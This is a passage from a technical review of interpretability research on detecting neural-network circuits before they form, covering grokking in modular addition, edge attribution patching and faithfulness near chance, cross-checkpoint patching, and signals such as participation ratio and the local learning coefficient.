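- **Efficiency and data.** They isolated memorisation by training on random labels, which no general rule can fit. These networks needed larger weights for the same logits as the dataset grew, and networks dominated by the general circuit did not.
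- **Ungrokking.** A network that had learned the general solution lost it when training continued on a small enough subset of the same data. Test accuracy fell sharply around a particular subset size.
- **Independence from the strength of weight decay.** The fall occurred at almost the same size whatever the strength of weight decay, as expected if only the relative efficiency of the circuits matters.
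- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, some networks should settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs did so, and one of them ended at 83 per cent test accuracy.

Semi-grokking is the weakest of these results. The theory allows it but does not require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of those runs would have generalised fully with more training. Ungrokking is harder to explain in other ways, because it follows from removing examples without adding any new ones. It also complicates early detection, because a general circuit that is growing, or even complete, can shrink again if the training data changes.

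### Challenges to the weight-decay explanation

The efficiency account relies on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that ordinary training has a similar but weaker tendency to favour efficient circuits. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a different reason for the delay. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by multiplying all its logits by a constant, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. Most of each training step goes into this scaling. Eventually the right answer's logit is so far above the others that rounding removes their contribution, the calculated loss becomes exactly zero, and learning stops.

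Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax function with one that grows more slowly and avoids the rounding errors. Networks that had been stuck at chance on the test set then grokked without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. In another experiment, they removed the scaling part of each training step, and the networks generalised without a long delay. Giving the network a more compact code for each number, which makes memorising harder, also removed the delay.

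Given these results, falling weight norms are not a dependable sign that a general circuit is forming. The 8,000-epoch warning in the main run is also not a fixed property of the circuit, since changing the loss function or the optimiser can shorten or eliminate the delay. The results do not refute the competition between circuits, and the restricted and excluded losses don't depend on why the general circuit comes to dominate.

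Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, dispute how such measures are linked to generalisation. They argue that weight decay makes the embeddings of the numbers more uniform, and that Fourier-based measures work because they indirectly measure this uniformity. They also argue that uniformity is not enough for grokking, because the distribution of training pairs limits test accuracy. The network may never generalise to a part of the table of sums that the training pairs don't cover. A progress measure would therefore be an incomplete forecast, since the same internal change could precede perfect accuracy on one dataset and mediocre accuracy on another.

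They propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert\phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\rVert$$

where p is the modulus, φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and φ(p) means φ(0). It requires no Fourier transform and no knowledge of the key frequencies. But Gu and colleagues report that it changes almost exactly as the test loss does, which makes it a good substitute for a test set and a poor early warning. Its value also depends on which frequencies a network has learned. On a circle of radius 1 with 113 numbers, consecutive numbers are 0.11 apart at frequency 2 and 1.98 apart at frequency 52. A fall within one run could still be informative, but comparing the values of two runs would not show which had the stronger circuit.

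### Different seeds and different algorithms

Restricted and excluded loss require a list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the output weights of the finished network. The list changes with the random starting point. Their main run used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, a second run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and a third used 40, 44 and 53. Anyone who applied the main run's list to either of the other networks would measure frequencies that network did not use, and would probably conclude that no circuit was growing.

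One remedy is to calculate the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and take the largest. Nanda and colleagues report that this gives broadly similar curves. A researcher then doesn't need to know in advance which frequencies the network will end up using, but still needs to know that it will use frequencies at all. Nanda and colleagues knew this only because they had reverse-engineered a finished network.

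Even on the same task, a network may combine the frequencies in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm described above the Clock. They found that transformers with fixed, uniform attention used an alternative, the Pizza, which averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle before working out the answer. Its logits at each frequency are

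$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The extra factor weakens the signal when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. After the researchers isolated a single circle in one such network, this formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

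Restricted loss would show a Pizza circuit growing but hide the pairs on which it fails. The measure keeps only the waves that depend on a + b, so it would replace the extra factor with its average over all pairs, about 0.64, and the circuit would appear equally good on every pair. The explanation of the Pizza circuit was also incomplete for some time. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed what the MLP block computes by trying every input, but had not explained how. A progress measure can evidently work without a complete explanation of the circuit, provided it captures the right part of the output.

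In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined the models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, the signals entering the first layer of neurons formed the same disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of their variance. They conclude that the pure Clock form does not arise in practice. However, Zhong and colleagues found a real difference at the other end of the network, in how far the final logits depend on a − b. Networks that share an algorithm could therefore still differ in how well they correct its weak spots.

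McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a method common to the variants, in which each frequency picks out a group of plausible answers and only the right answer belongs to every group. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine it modulo 91. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that six frequencies chosen at random have at least a 90 per cent chance of putting the right answer ahead of the others by a tenth of its score. The networks of Nanda and colleagues typically used three to five. Since almost any small set will do, it is safer to track the number of strong frequencies than any particular frequency.

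### Predicting the circuit from early weights

Research from 2026 begins to work forwards from the start of training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks that add modulo 23. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies. By the end, each neuron responds to just one. The researchers show that the winner depends on two properties of the initial weights: how strong each frequency is, and how well its phase (the position of its peaks) in the input weights matches its phase in the output weights. If φ is the input phase and ψ the output phase, the mismatch is

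$$D = 2\phi - \psi$$

The frequency's strength grows at a rate that depends on cos D, while training gradually moves D towards zero. A frequency that starts strong and well aligned therefore outgrows the others. This is an example of the pruning picture, in which the eventual circuit is already present in rough form. In this case, a researcher could in principle identify it before training begins.

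The main proof covers a simplified case with very small initial weights, neurons that square their input, and training on every possible pair. This leaves no test set, so there is no grokking. When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs, the same competition took place during memorisation, but with more noise. They tracked it with two measures that can be calculated during training. The first is the average mismatch |sin D|, and the second is how concentrated each neuron's weights are in a few Fourier coefficients, which equals 1 for a single coefficient and 1/n for n equal ones.

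Their account of the phases differs from the earlier one. After memorisation, the winning frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the others, so formation and clean-up overlapped, and test loss dropped sharply while the total size of the weights was still rising. In a slower stage from about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and accuracy rose slowly towards 100 per cent. The boundaries between phases may therefore depend on the architecture and the strength of weight decay, and there is no reason to expect a fixed delay between formation and clean-up in other networks.

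He and colleagues also describe a problem with the behavioural test. Their networks add the embeddings of the two numbers, so they give the same answer to 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. A network that has memorised one of these gets the other right without a general circuit. When three quarters of all pairs are in the training set, most test pairs have their mirror image in it. Test accuracy can therefore rise even if the circuit isn't growing, unless the researcher removes those test pairs.

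According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer usually shows the circular arrangement of numbers before that arrangement stabilises in the embedding. This suggests that measuring the output weights would give an earlier signal than measuring the embedding.

All these measures assume that frequencies are the right thing to look for. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that showing Fourier features can solve modular addition does not explain why training finds them. It tries to derive the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data, using the largest terms in the early weight updates. So far, this approach applies only to a two-layer network on this one task. If it worked for other tasks, researchers could predict a circuit's form from the data and build a measure before training. Other researchers have proposed measures based on information theory,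 which require less knowledge of the circuit.

The long plateau before test loss falls may also be unusual. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 per cent or more of the possible pairs, training and test loss fell together, so there was no plateau during which measuring a hidden circuit could give early warning. Language models train on far more data than these networks did, and typically repeat each passage far fewer times than these networks repeated each sum. Barez and colleagues list dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes through the data among the differences between grokking experiments and large-scale language-model training. They report that no study has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply to the latter.

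## Finding a circuit at a checkpoint where the model still fails the task

Researchers could measure a weak modular-addition circuit because they had a formula for the finished one. They rarely have such a formula for a language model, so they choose a behaviour and search for the smallest part of the network that accounts for it. This is reasonable for a finished model, but at a checkpoint where the circuit is still weak, the model hardly shows the behaviour and researchers have almost nothing to explain.

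In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of search throughout training. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at 154 checkpoints each: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000, or about 300 billion tokens.

### The discovery procedure

The search starts with pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. For indirect object identification, one of the four tasks, a clean prompt might be "After Anna and Tom sat down, Anna passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Tom". The corrupted prompt changes the second "Anna" to "Tom", which makes "Anna" the right answer. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so differences between the model's activations on them mostly reflect the information that decides the answer.

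The researcher also needs a continuous metric M. For this task, it is the logit of "Tom" minus the logit of "Anna".

The next step is to find out which edges of the network matter. Exact activation patching tests one edge at a time and needs a separate run of the model for each. GPT-2 small, an early language model that many circuit studies use, has 32,491 edges. Testing them all at 154 checkpoints would take about five million runs for a single set of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

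$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts. The loss L is −M, and ∇_v L(s) is its gradient with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt s. The score is the size of the change multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it.

This estimate fails if the gradient is zero at the clean prompt. For example, the metric might rise from 0 to 1 as an edge's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1 for higher activations. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

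Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Their method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

The symbols z and z′ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of blends, usually five. The derivative again measures sensitivity to the input of v. In the example, if the blends move the activation in equal steps, its values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and zero at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is 0.6. This is still below the true effect of 1, but the search would no longer overlook the edge.

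The scores remain approximate. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed and colleagues found that plain EAP scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in exact patching results. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG gave more faithful circuits than EAP on many tasks, though exact patching sometimes did better than both. They ran these comparisons on a fully trained model, so the results don't show how accurate the scores are early in training.

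Researchers then rank the edges by absolute score, because an edge that lowers the right answer's logit is also part of the computation. They build a candidate circuit from the highest-scoring edges, and test it by giving every other edge its activation from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness compares the result with the full model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

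A value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts.

Tigges and colleagues used a binary search to look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 80 per cent, over sizes from one edge to 5 per cent of all edges. The search tests a middle size, then tries smaller circuits if that one passes and larger ones if it fails. It finds the smallest passing circuit only if adding edges never lowers faithfulness.

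The choice of threshold is partly subjective. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) applies a similar procedure to checkpoints saved as trained models continue training on new facts. It notes that a low threshold may leave out important edges, while a high one gives a dense circuit that is harder to analyse.

### Why faithfulness breaks down near chance

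If a model shows no trace of the behaviour, it scores the same on clean and corrupted prompts. Corrupting every edge then leaves the score unchanged, so an empty circuit matches the model's performance exactly, and the faithfulness formula becomes zero divided by zero.

A half-trained model is more likely to have a slight preference for the right answer. The made-up numbers below compare it with a fully trained model.

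| | Trained model | Early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's score | 3.00 | 0.06 |
| Score on corrupted prompts | −3.00 | −0.02 |
| Circuit's score | 1.50 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.05 |
| Faithfulness, best estimate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness, range | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.13 to 1.38 |

The circuits' scores have the same error, but in the trained model it is tiny compared with the gap of 6 between clean and corrupted prompts. At the early checkpoint that gap is only 0.08, so the candidate circuit could be almost useless or better than the whole model. The table also leaves out any error in the clean and corrupted scores. If each were off by 0.05 in the direction that narrows the gap, the denominator would be −0.02 and faithfulness would change sign.

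More prompts would reduce the error. Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts for indirect object identification, which would give an error of 0.05 if the score's standard deviation across prompts were about 0.42. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, measuring the early circuit's faithfulness to within 0.05 would take about 11,000 prompts, which templates can easily generate. Tigges and colleagues report that larger datasets did not give significantly better results, but early checkpoints may need more prompts than later ones.

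Noise also affects which circuit the search selects. If the error of 0.05 is one standard error, a circuit with a true faithfulness of zero has about a one-in-ten chance of passing the 80 per cent threshold. The binary search would test about 11 sizes in a network with as many edges as GPT-2 small, and each test is another chance for a useless circuit to pass. A faithfulness above 1 is not a reliable sign of such an error, because it can be genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), citing work by Miller and colleagues, notes that circuits can recover more than the full model's logit difference, and that the score depends on the ablation method.

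Even a precise measurement might reflect something other than the circuit of interest. In a subject–verb agreement task, the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is" after "The apples in the bowl". An early model might raise the logit of "are" after any plural noun, without identifying the subject. It would get a positive score, and the search could find a faithful circuit for this cruder rule.

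Researchers sometimes deal with poor performance by removing the prompts the model gets wrong. In one task that is hard for small models, Hanna and colleagues excluded prompts on which GPT-2 small did not clearly prefer the right answer, leaving 198. At an early checkpoint, this filter would remove nearly every prompt, and many of those left would be ones the model got right by luck.

Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found at early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. They began their detailed tests of the indirect-object circuit only after every type of attention head in it had appeared. Few of their 154 checkpoints fall in the period when the circuit formed. They found that name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, and Pythia has only three checkpoints in that range, at 2.1, 4.2 and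 6.3 billion tokens.

Dividing by the trained model's gap instead of the early model's partly solves this problem. The early circuit in the table would then have 1 per cent of the final effect, give or take 0.8 percentage points. This figure correctly shows a small effect, barely distinguishable from zero, but it doesn't help the researcher choose the circuit's edges.

### Necessity in OLMo-2-1B

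Testing whether a model needs a circuit runs into the same problem. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. Eight came from the main stage of training and two from short final stages on curated data. For each prompt, they used EAP-IG to select the highest-scoring attention heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components that recurred in at least 95 per cent of its prompts. They then measured

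$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

where acc_circuit is accuracy after ablating the circuit, acc_random is accuracy after ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, and acc_intact is the unaltered model's accuracy. A positive value means that removing the circuit does more damage than removing the random set.

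For most of the main stage, accuracy stayed near chance on addition, science questions and a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. Li and Subramani found necessity hard to interpret on these tasks because ablation could lower accuracy only slightly. A model that scores 27 per cent on questions with four options can lose only 2 percentage points before it reaches chance. Their main experiments used 200 test questions, so sampling error alone is about 3 points.

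Accuracy rose in the final stages, from 2 to 37 per cent on addition and from 38 to 98 per cent on the colour task. Ablating the largest colour circuits, built from the top 30 per cent of components for each prompt, then reduced accuracy to 28–30 per cent, compared with 38–63 per cent for random sets. Ablating random sets did as much damage as ablating circuits built from the top 10 per cent. The model has only 272 heads and MLP blocks, so removing even a few at random lowers accuracy considerably.

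Indirect object identification was the exception. Its largest circuit had a necessity of 50 to 70 per cent from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, which suggests that the test can work early in training if the model already has some of the ability. After the final stages, necessity fell to between 9 and 13 per cent.

Each prompt's circuit had the most in common with the task's circuit in the first 32 billion tokens, when the shared components made up 44 to 67 per cent of it. The model was still failing most of the tasks then, so consistency across prompts was misleading. The shared components may do general work that any prompt requires. In five fully trained models, Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks generally damaged a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit.

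### Continuous measures of performance

Li and Subramani selected components by their effect on the log-probability of the right answer, but judged necessity by accuracy. Measuring necessity in log-probability too might have revealed effects too small to change the model's answers.

The choice of measure can affect when an ability seems to appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, gave models a string of random tokens twice and tested how well they predicted the second copy. In a 125-million-parameter model, the average rank of the right token improved a little earlier than accuracy did. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so the right token can rise from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second place without changing accuracy. However, both measures changed abruptly at about the same time, so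 rank gave only slightly earlier warning.

The right token's rank can also improve without an induction head. If a string contains 50 different tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary, a model with no relevant ability ranks the right one about 25,000th on average. A model that ranks the string's tokens above all others, but in random order, ranks it about 25th. This is nearly all the possible improvement, yet the model would be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Real networks can go through such a stage. Aoyama and colleagues cite experiments by Edelman and colleagues in which transformers first learned how often each symbol had appeared, and only later which symbol tended to follow which. Comparing the right token's logit with the logits of other tokens from the same string would largely remove this effect.

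Another weakness of probability differences is that they stay small early in training, when the model gives little probability to any of the candidate answers. In the Greater-Than task, a model reads that a war lasted from 1732 to 17-something and should complete the second year with a number above 32. Because there are many right answers, Tigges and colleagues subtract the total probability of the invalid endings from that of the valid ones. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over about 50,000 tokens, so all hundred two-digit endings have a combined probability of about 0.002. Until the model gives these endings more probability, the score can't rise above about 0.002, even if the valid endings get all of it. A difference in logits, or in the logarithms of the two totals, doesn't have this limit.

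Researchers can also score edges with KL divergence, which needs no right answer. It measures how far apart the model's output distributions are before and after corrupting an edge. Plain EAP can't use KL divergence because it takes the gradient at the clean prompt, where the two distributions are identical and the gradient is zero. Hanna and colleagues point out that the blended prompts in EAP-IG solve this problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that researchers typically also judge the finished circuit by KL divergence, so scoring edges with it targets the same quantity.

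KL divergence suits a failing model because it measures any change in the model's predictions. But an edge can then score highly just because it carries information about the changed word, even if it doesn't make the right answer more likely. KL divergence is therefore more useful for a first look at where the relevant information goes, while a logit difference is better for finding components that support the right answer.

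### Scores for a known function

When researchers know what a component should do, they can test for that directly, whether or not the model gives the right answer. For induction heads, they use the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues write it for a string of n random tokens that appears twice:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha\!\left(x_i,\; x_{i-(n-1)}\right)$$

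Here α is the head's attention from the token at position i to the token that followed its previous occurrence. For the string "red cup sky red cup sky", n is 3, and the formula uses the attention from the second "red", at position 4, to the first "cup", at position 2. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

In Aoyama and colleagues' models, the abrupt improvement in recall always came after the rise in the prefix-matching score. The score could therefore serve as an early sign of the improvement, but it has to be compared with the score expected from random attention. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores only about 0.014 on two copies of a 50-token string, but can score much higher on a shorter string. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a head needs a score of 0.72 to stand out from it in a model that reads only four tokens at a time, and 0.16 in one that reads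 16.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) applies a similar test to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. It counts a head as an induction head if its attention to the induction target is more than 50 times its attention elsewhere. Two-thirds of the heads that met this threshold at the end of training had already met it within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, though many other heads that met it early later stopped meeting it.

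These tests don't require a search for edges or a finished model, but they can miss parts of the circuit. Xu found that some heads stopped passing the test for induction heads and instead attended to earlier copies of the current token, but ablation showed that they still contributed to induction. Researchers also need to ablate the heads they find to measure their causal effect.

Tigges and colleagues used comparable scores for other functions. For name-mover heads, they calculated what a head would write to the output if it attended fully to a name, and checked whether that name's logit would be among the five highest. This works even if the model never answers correctly. But they added up the scores only for heads in the circuits that EAP-IG had found at each checkpoint, so their earliest values depend on circuits that they describe as generally not meaningful. Scoring every head, as Xu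 did, avoids this problem.

For many abilities, nobody has worked out the mechanism, so there is no function to test for.

### Measuring the finished circuit at earlier checkpoints

Researchers can also find a circuit in the finished model and measure the same components at every earlier checkpoint. This fits the working definition of a weak but growing circuit, which is based on a fixed set of components. It also keeps noise at the early checkpoints from affecting which components they select.

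Ou and colleagues did something similar in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), which followed GPT-2 small as it learned new facts. They took circuits from several key checkpoints, imposed each one on the model at all the other checkpoints, and measured how often the right answer was among the top ten predictions. They concluded that structural changes around a turning point in training were crucial to the circuit's improvement.

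A rising score does not prove that training was strengthening this circuit in particular. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tested three circuits over ten epochs of further training on facts. The circuits came from the model before this training, at the epoch with the best factual performance, and at the end. The first circuit, like the last, performed best in the final epochs. So edges selected before the model learned the new facts also came to support good performance. To show that the finished circuit is special, a researcher would need to compare it with other sets of edges of the same size.

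The circuit from the best epoch peaked at epoch 7 and then got worse, so the shape of the curve depends on which checkpoint the circuit comes from. A circuit from the end of training will also miss any component that contributed early on but was later replaced by another.

The more basic limitation is that a developer who wants a warning doesn't yet have the finished model, though a smaller model that has completed training might serve as a guide. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters solve indirect object identification in much the same way, with some differences in the types of heads involved. A developer can therefore use a small model to get an idea of what kinds of heads to look for in a larger one, but not to identify the particular heads.

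### Patching between checkpoints

Ordinary patching takes its replacement activations from the same model on another prompt. If the model fails on every prompt, it may never produce the activations of a working circuit. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes this difficulty in models that have learned contradictory biographies, which may fail to retrieve the intended fact or mix it up with the conflicting one. The paper instead takes activations from a reference model, trained from the same base model but only on consistent biographies.

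Prakash and colleagues introduced this technique, cross-model activation patching, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They gave the same prompt to Llama-7B and to fine-tuned versions of it that were better at tracking objects in a text, then copied the outputs of groups of attention heads from the fine-tuned models into the original. Replacing the outputs of just one group, the heads that retrieve the answer, raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' level. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies the same technique to GPT-2 small after 1 to 100 epochs of fine-tuning on indirect object identification.

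The technique could work in both directions between checkpoints. Copying a component's output from a late checkpoint into an early one tests whether the early model lacks only that component. Copying from early to late tests whether the early component already works when the rest of the circuit is fully developed. The second direction is especially promising for weak circuits. In the product model of gradual growth, where a circuit's output is ab, an early checkpoint might have a = 0.5 and b = 0.05. Ablating the first part there would change the output by only 0.025, but the same part would produce an output of 0.5 in the finished model, where b = 1. The test could therefore detect a previous-token head that has formed before any induction head uses its output.

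There are two main difficulties with interpreting the results:

- **Incompatible representations.** The studies above compare closely related models, usually a finished model and a further-trained copy. Checkpoints from the beginning and end of pretraining may represent the same information in different ways. If so, a working component could fail after the transfer because the other model can't read its output.
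- **Borrowed answers.** A late component's output reflects everything that the late model computed before it. If the component writes the answer itself, as a name-mover head does, the early model may succeed without having any of the circuit. Patching components from earlier steps in the circuit is more informative.

*Weight Patching* (2026) argues that activation patching shows where information starts to affect the output, which may not be where training stored the new ability. Copying a component's weights from one model to the other tests what that component has learned, because the copied component has to work with the inputs it gets from the receiving model.

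### Numerical precision at the earliest checkpoints

A weak circuit's signals can be so small that rounding distorts them. Researchers often run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If two logits are in this range, the format can't reliably represent a difference of 0.06, the full model's score in the invented example. The spacing in the same range is about 0.008 in fp16, another 16-bit format, and about one millionth with 32-bit numbers.

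Xu had to use 32-bit numbers for the early checkpoints of Pythia 1B because some of the baseline attention values were too small to represent in fp16, which left the ratio of target attention to baseline attention undefined. Xu used fp16 throughout for OLMo 1B and OLMoE, whose first public checkpoints come much later, at about 2 billion and 20 billion tokens respectively. OLMoE already has an induction circuit by then, so its public checkpoints cannot show the circuit's weak stage at any precision.

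## Detecting growth without knowing the circuit

A developer worried about an ability that nobody has studied may have no task to use in a circuit search and no known function to score. They can still look for signs that some part of the network is reorganising, and researchers have proposed several such signals that do not require identifying the circuit first.

### The variety of a head's outputs

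Xu measures how much an attention head's output varies from one text to another. The inputs are 2,000 sequences of mostly random tokens, each containing a pair AB and ending with a second A. Xu records the head's output at that second A, which gives a matrix with one row per sequence. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which the rows lie, with a singular value σ_i for the strength of each. The participation ratio (PR) is

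$$\text{PR} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares p_i, so the PR is roughly the number of directions the head uses. If two directions have equal shares, the entropy is ln 2 and the PR is 2.0. If four directions have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 and the PR about 1.2, because the head writes nearly the same thing every time. (Many papers use the same name for 1/Σp_i², which would give 2.0 and 1.06.)

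A head that attends to a default position regardless of the text should have a low PR. An induction head copies a different random token in each sequence, so its PR should be high. The clearest example is L4.H4 in Pythia 1B (layer 4, head 4, counting from zero). In the finished model, it has the highest induction selectivity, which is the attention ratio in Xu's test for induction heads.

| Training tokens (billions) | PR | Induction selectivity |
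|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 299.9 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The PR rose tenfold between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity passed Xu's threshold of 50 between 1.07 and 6.29 billion. Because there are so few checkpoints, the PR's lead could be anything from about 0.5 to 6.2 billion tokens. The lead also depends on the threshold. At five later checkpoints, Xu calculated selectivity for random positions instead of the induction target, and 99 per cent of the scores were below about 2.1. A lower threshold might therefore have detected L4.H4 at 1.07 billion tokens, one checkpoint after the PR rose.

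It is unclear what the head was doing at 0.5 billion tokens. Its selectivity of 0.2 means it gave the induction target less attention than other positions, and its PR halved by the next checkpoint before rising again. The first rise could reflect some other text-dependent behaviour that induction later replaced.

Xu found a high PR at or before the threshold crossing in all ten of the final induction heads examined, across Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The PR also rose and fell in heads that learned induction and later lost it. But these heads were already known to perform induction at some stage, so the result doesn't show how often a high PR leads to something else. Xu notes that the PR marks specialised computation in general, and that a separate test is needed to identify which kind. When heads are ranked by their PR over all of training, many others rank above the induction heads, including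 attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token. Sinks make up 52 to 81 per cent of all heads in the three finished models.

The calculation doesn't need correct answers, but it does depend on the task. Xu chose sequences with an induction pattern and measured the heads at the exact position where induction would act. For an unknown ability, nobody would know which sequences or positions to use.

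A related signal can be measured without prompts. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) calculates the singular values of the most recent changes to the network's weights, typically about ten. A widening gap between the largest values and the rest means that training is concentrating on a few directions. The paper describes grokking and circuit formation as consequences of this gap. Because the calculation uses no text, the gap cannot show what those directions are for. Xu's comparison of heads in the three models found a similar limit with a simpler measure of the weights. Heads with more varied outputs tended to have more varied output weights, with a rank correlation of 0.32 over 640 heads, but the weights did not predict which heads performed induction.

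### The shape of the loss around a checkpoint

Another approach measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low, using the local learning coefficient (LLC) from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. A model's solution is simple in this sense if its weights can change in many ways without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and λ is the LLC.

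With a single weight w and a loss of w², the settings within ε of the minimum cover a length of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the minimum is flatter and λ is 1/4. Two weights that each have their own squared term give a λ of 1. The product model of gradual growth, where the loss is ½(1 − ab)², also has two weights, but every pair with ab = 1 minimizes the loss. Moving away from such a pair raises the loss in only one independent direction, so λ is 1/2.

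Nobody can calculate this volume for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ by sampling:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here w* is the checkpoint's weights and ℓ_n is the loss on n samples of text. The average is over weights w reached by taking noisy training steps from w*, with a penalty for moving too far away. The constant β sets how strongly the loss guides those steps. If the loss rises a lot on average, the estimate is high.

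*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracks the LLC of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks. It divides training into stages wherever the LLC curve flattens, then uses other measurements to find what changed in each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
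| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

In LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were already starting to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any measurable sign of the circuit. This is the most interesting result for early detection, but Hoogland and colleagues found it by comparing the weights of particular heads, and they knew which heads to compare because they had seen the finished circuit. The LLC could only show that something in the model was changing. A plateau is also hard to recognise until the curve starts to move again, so stage boundaries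 are partly identified in retrospect.

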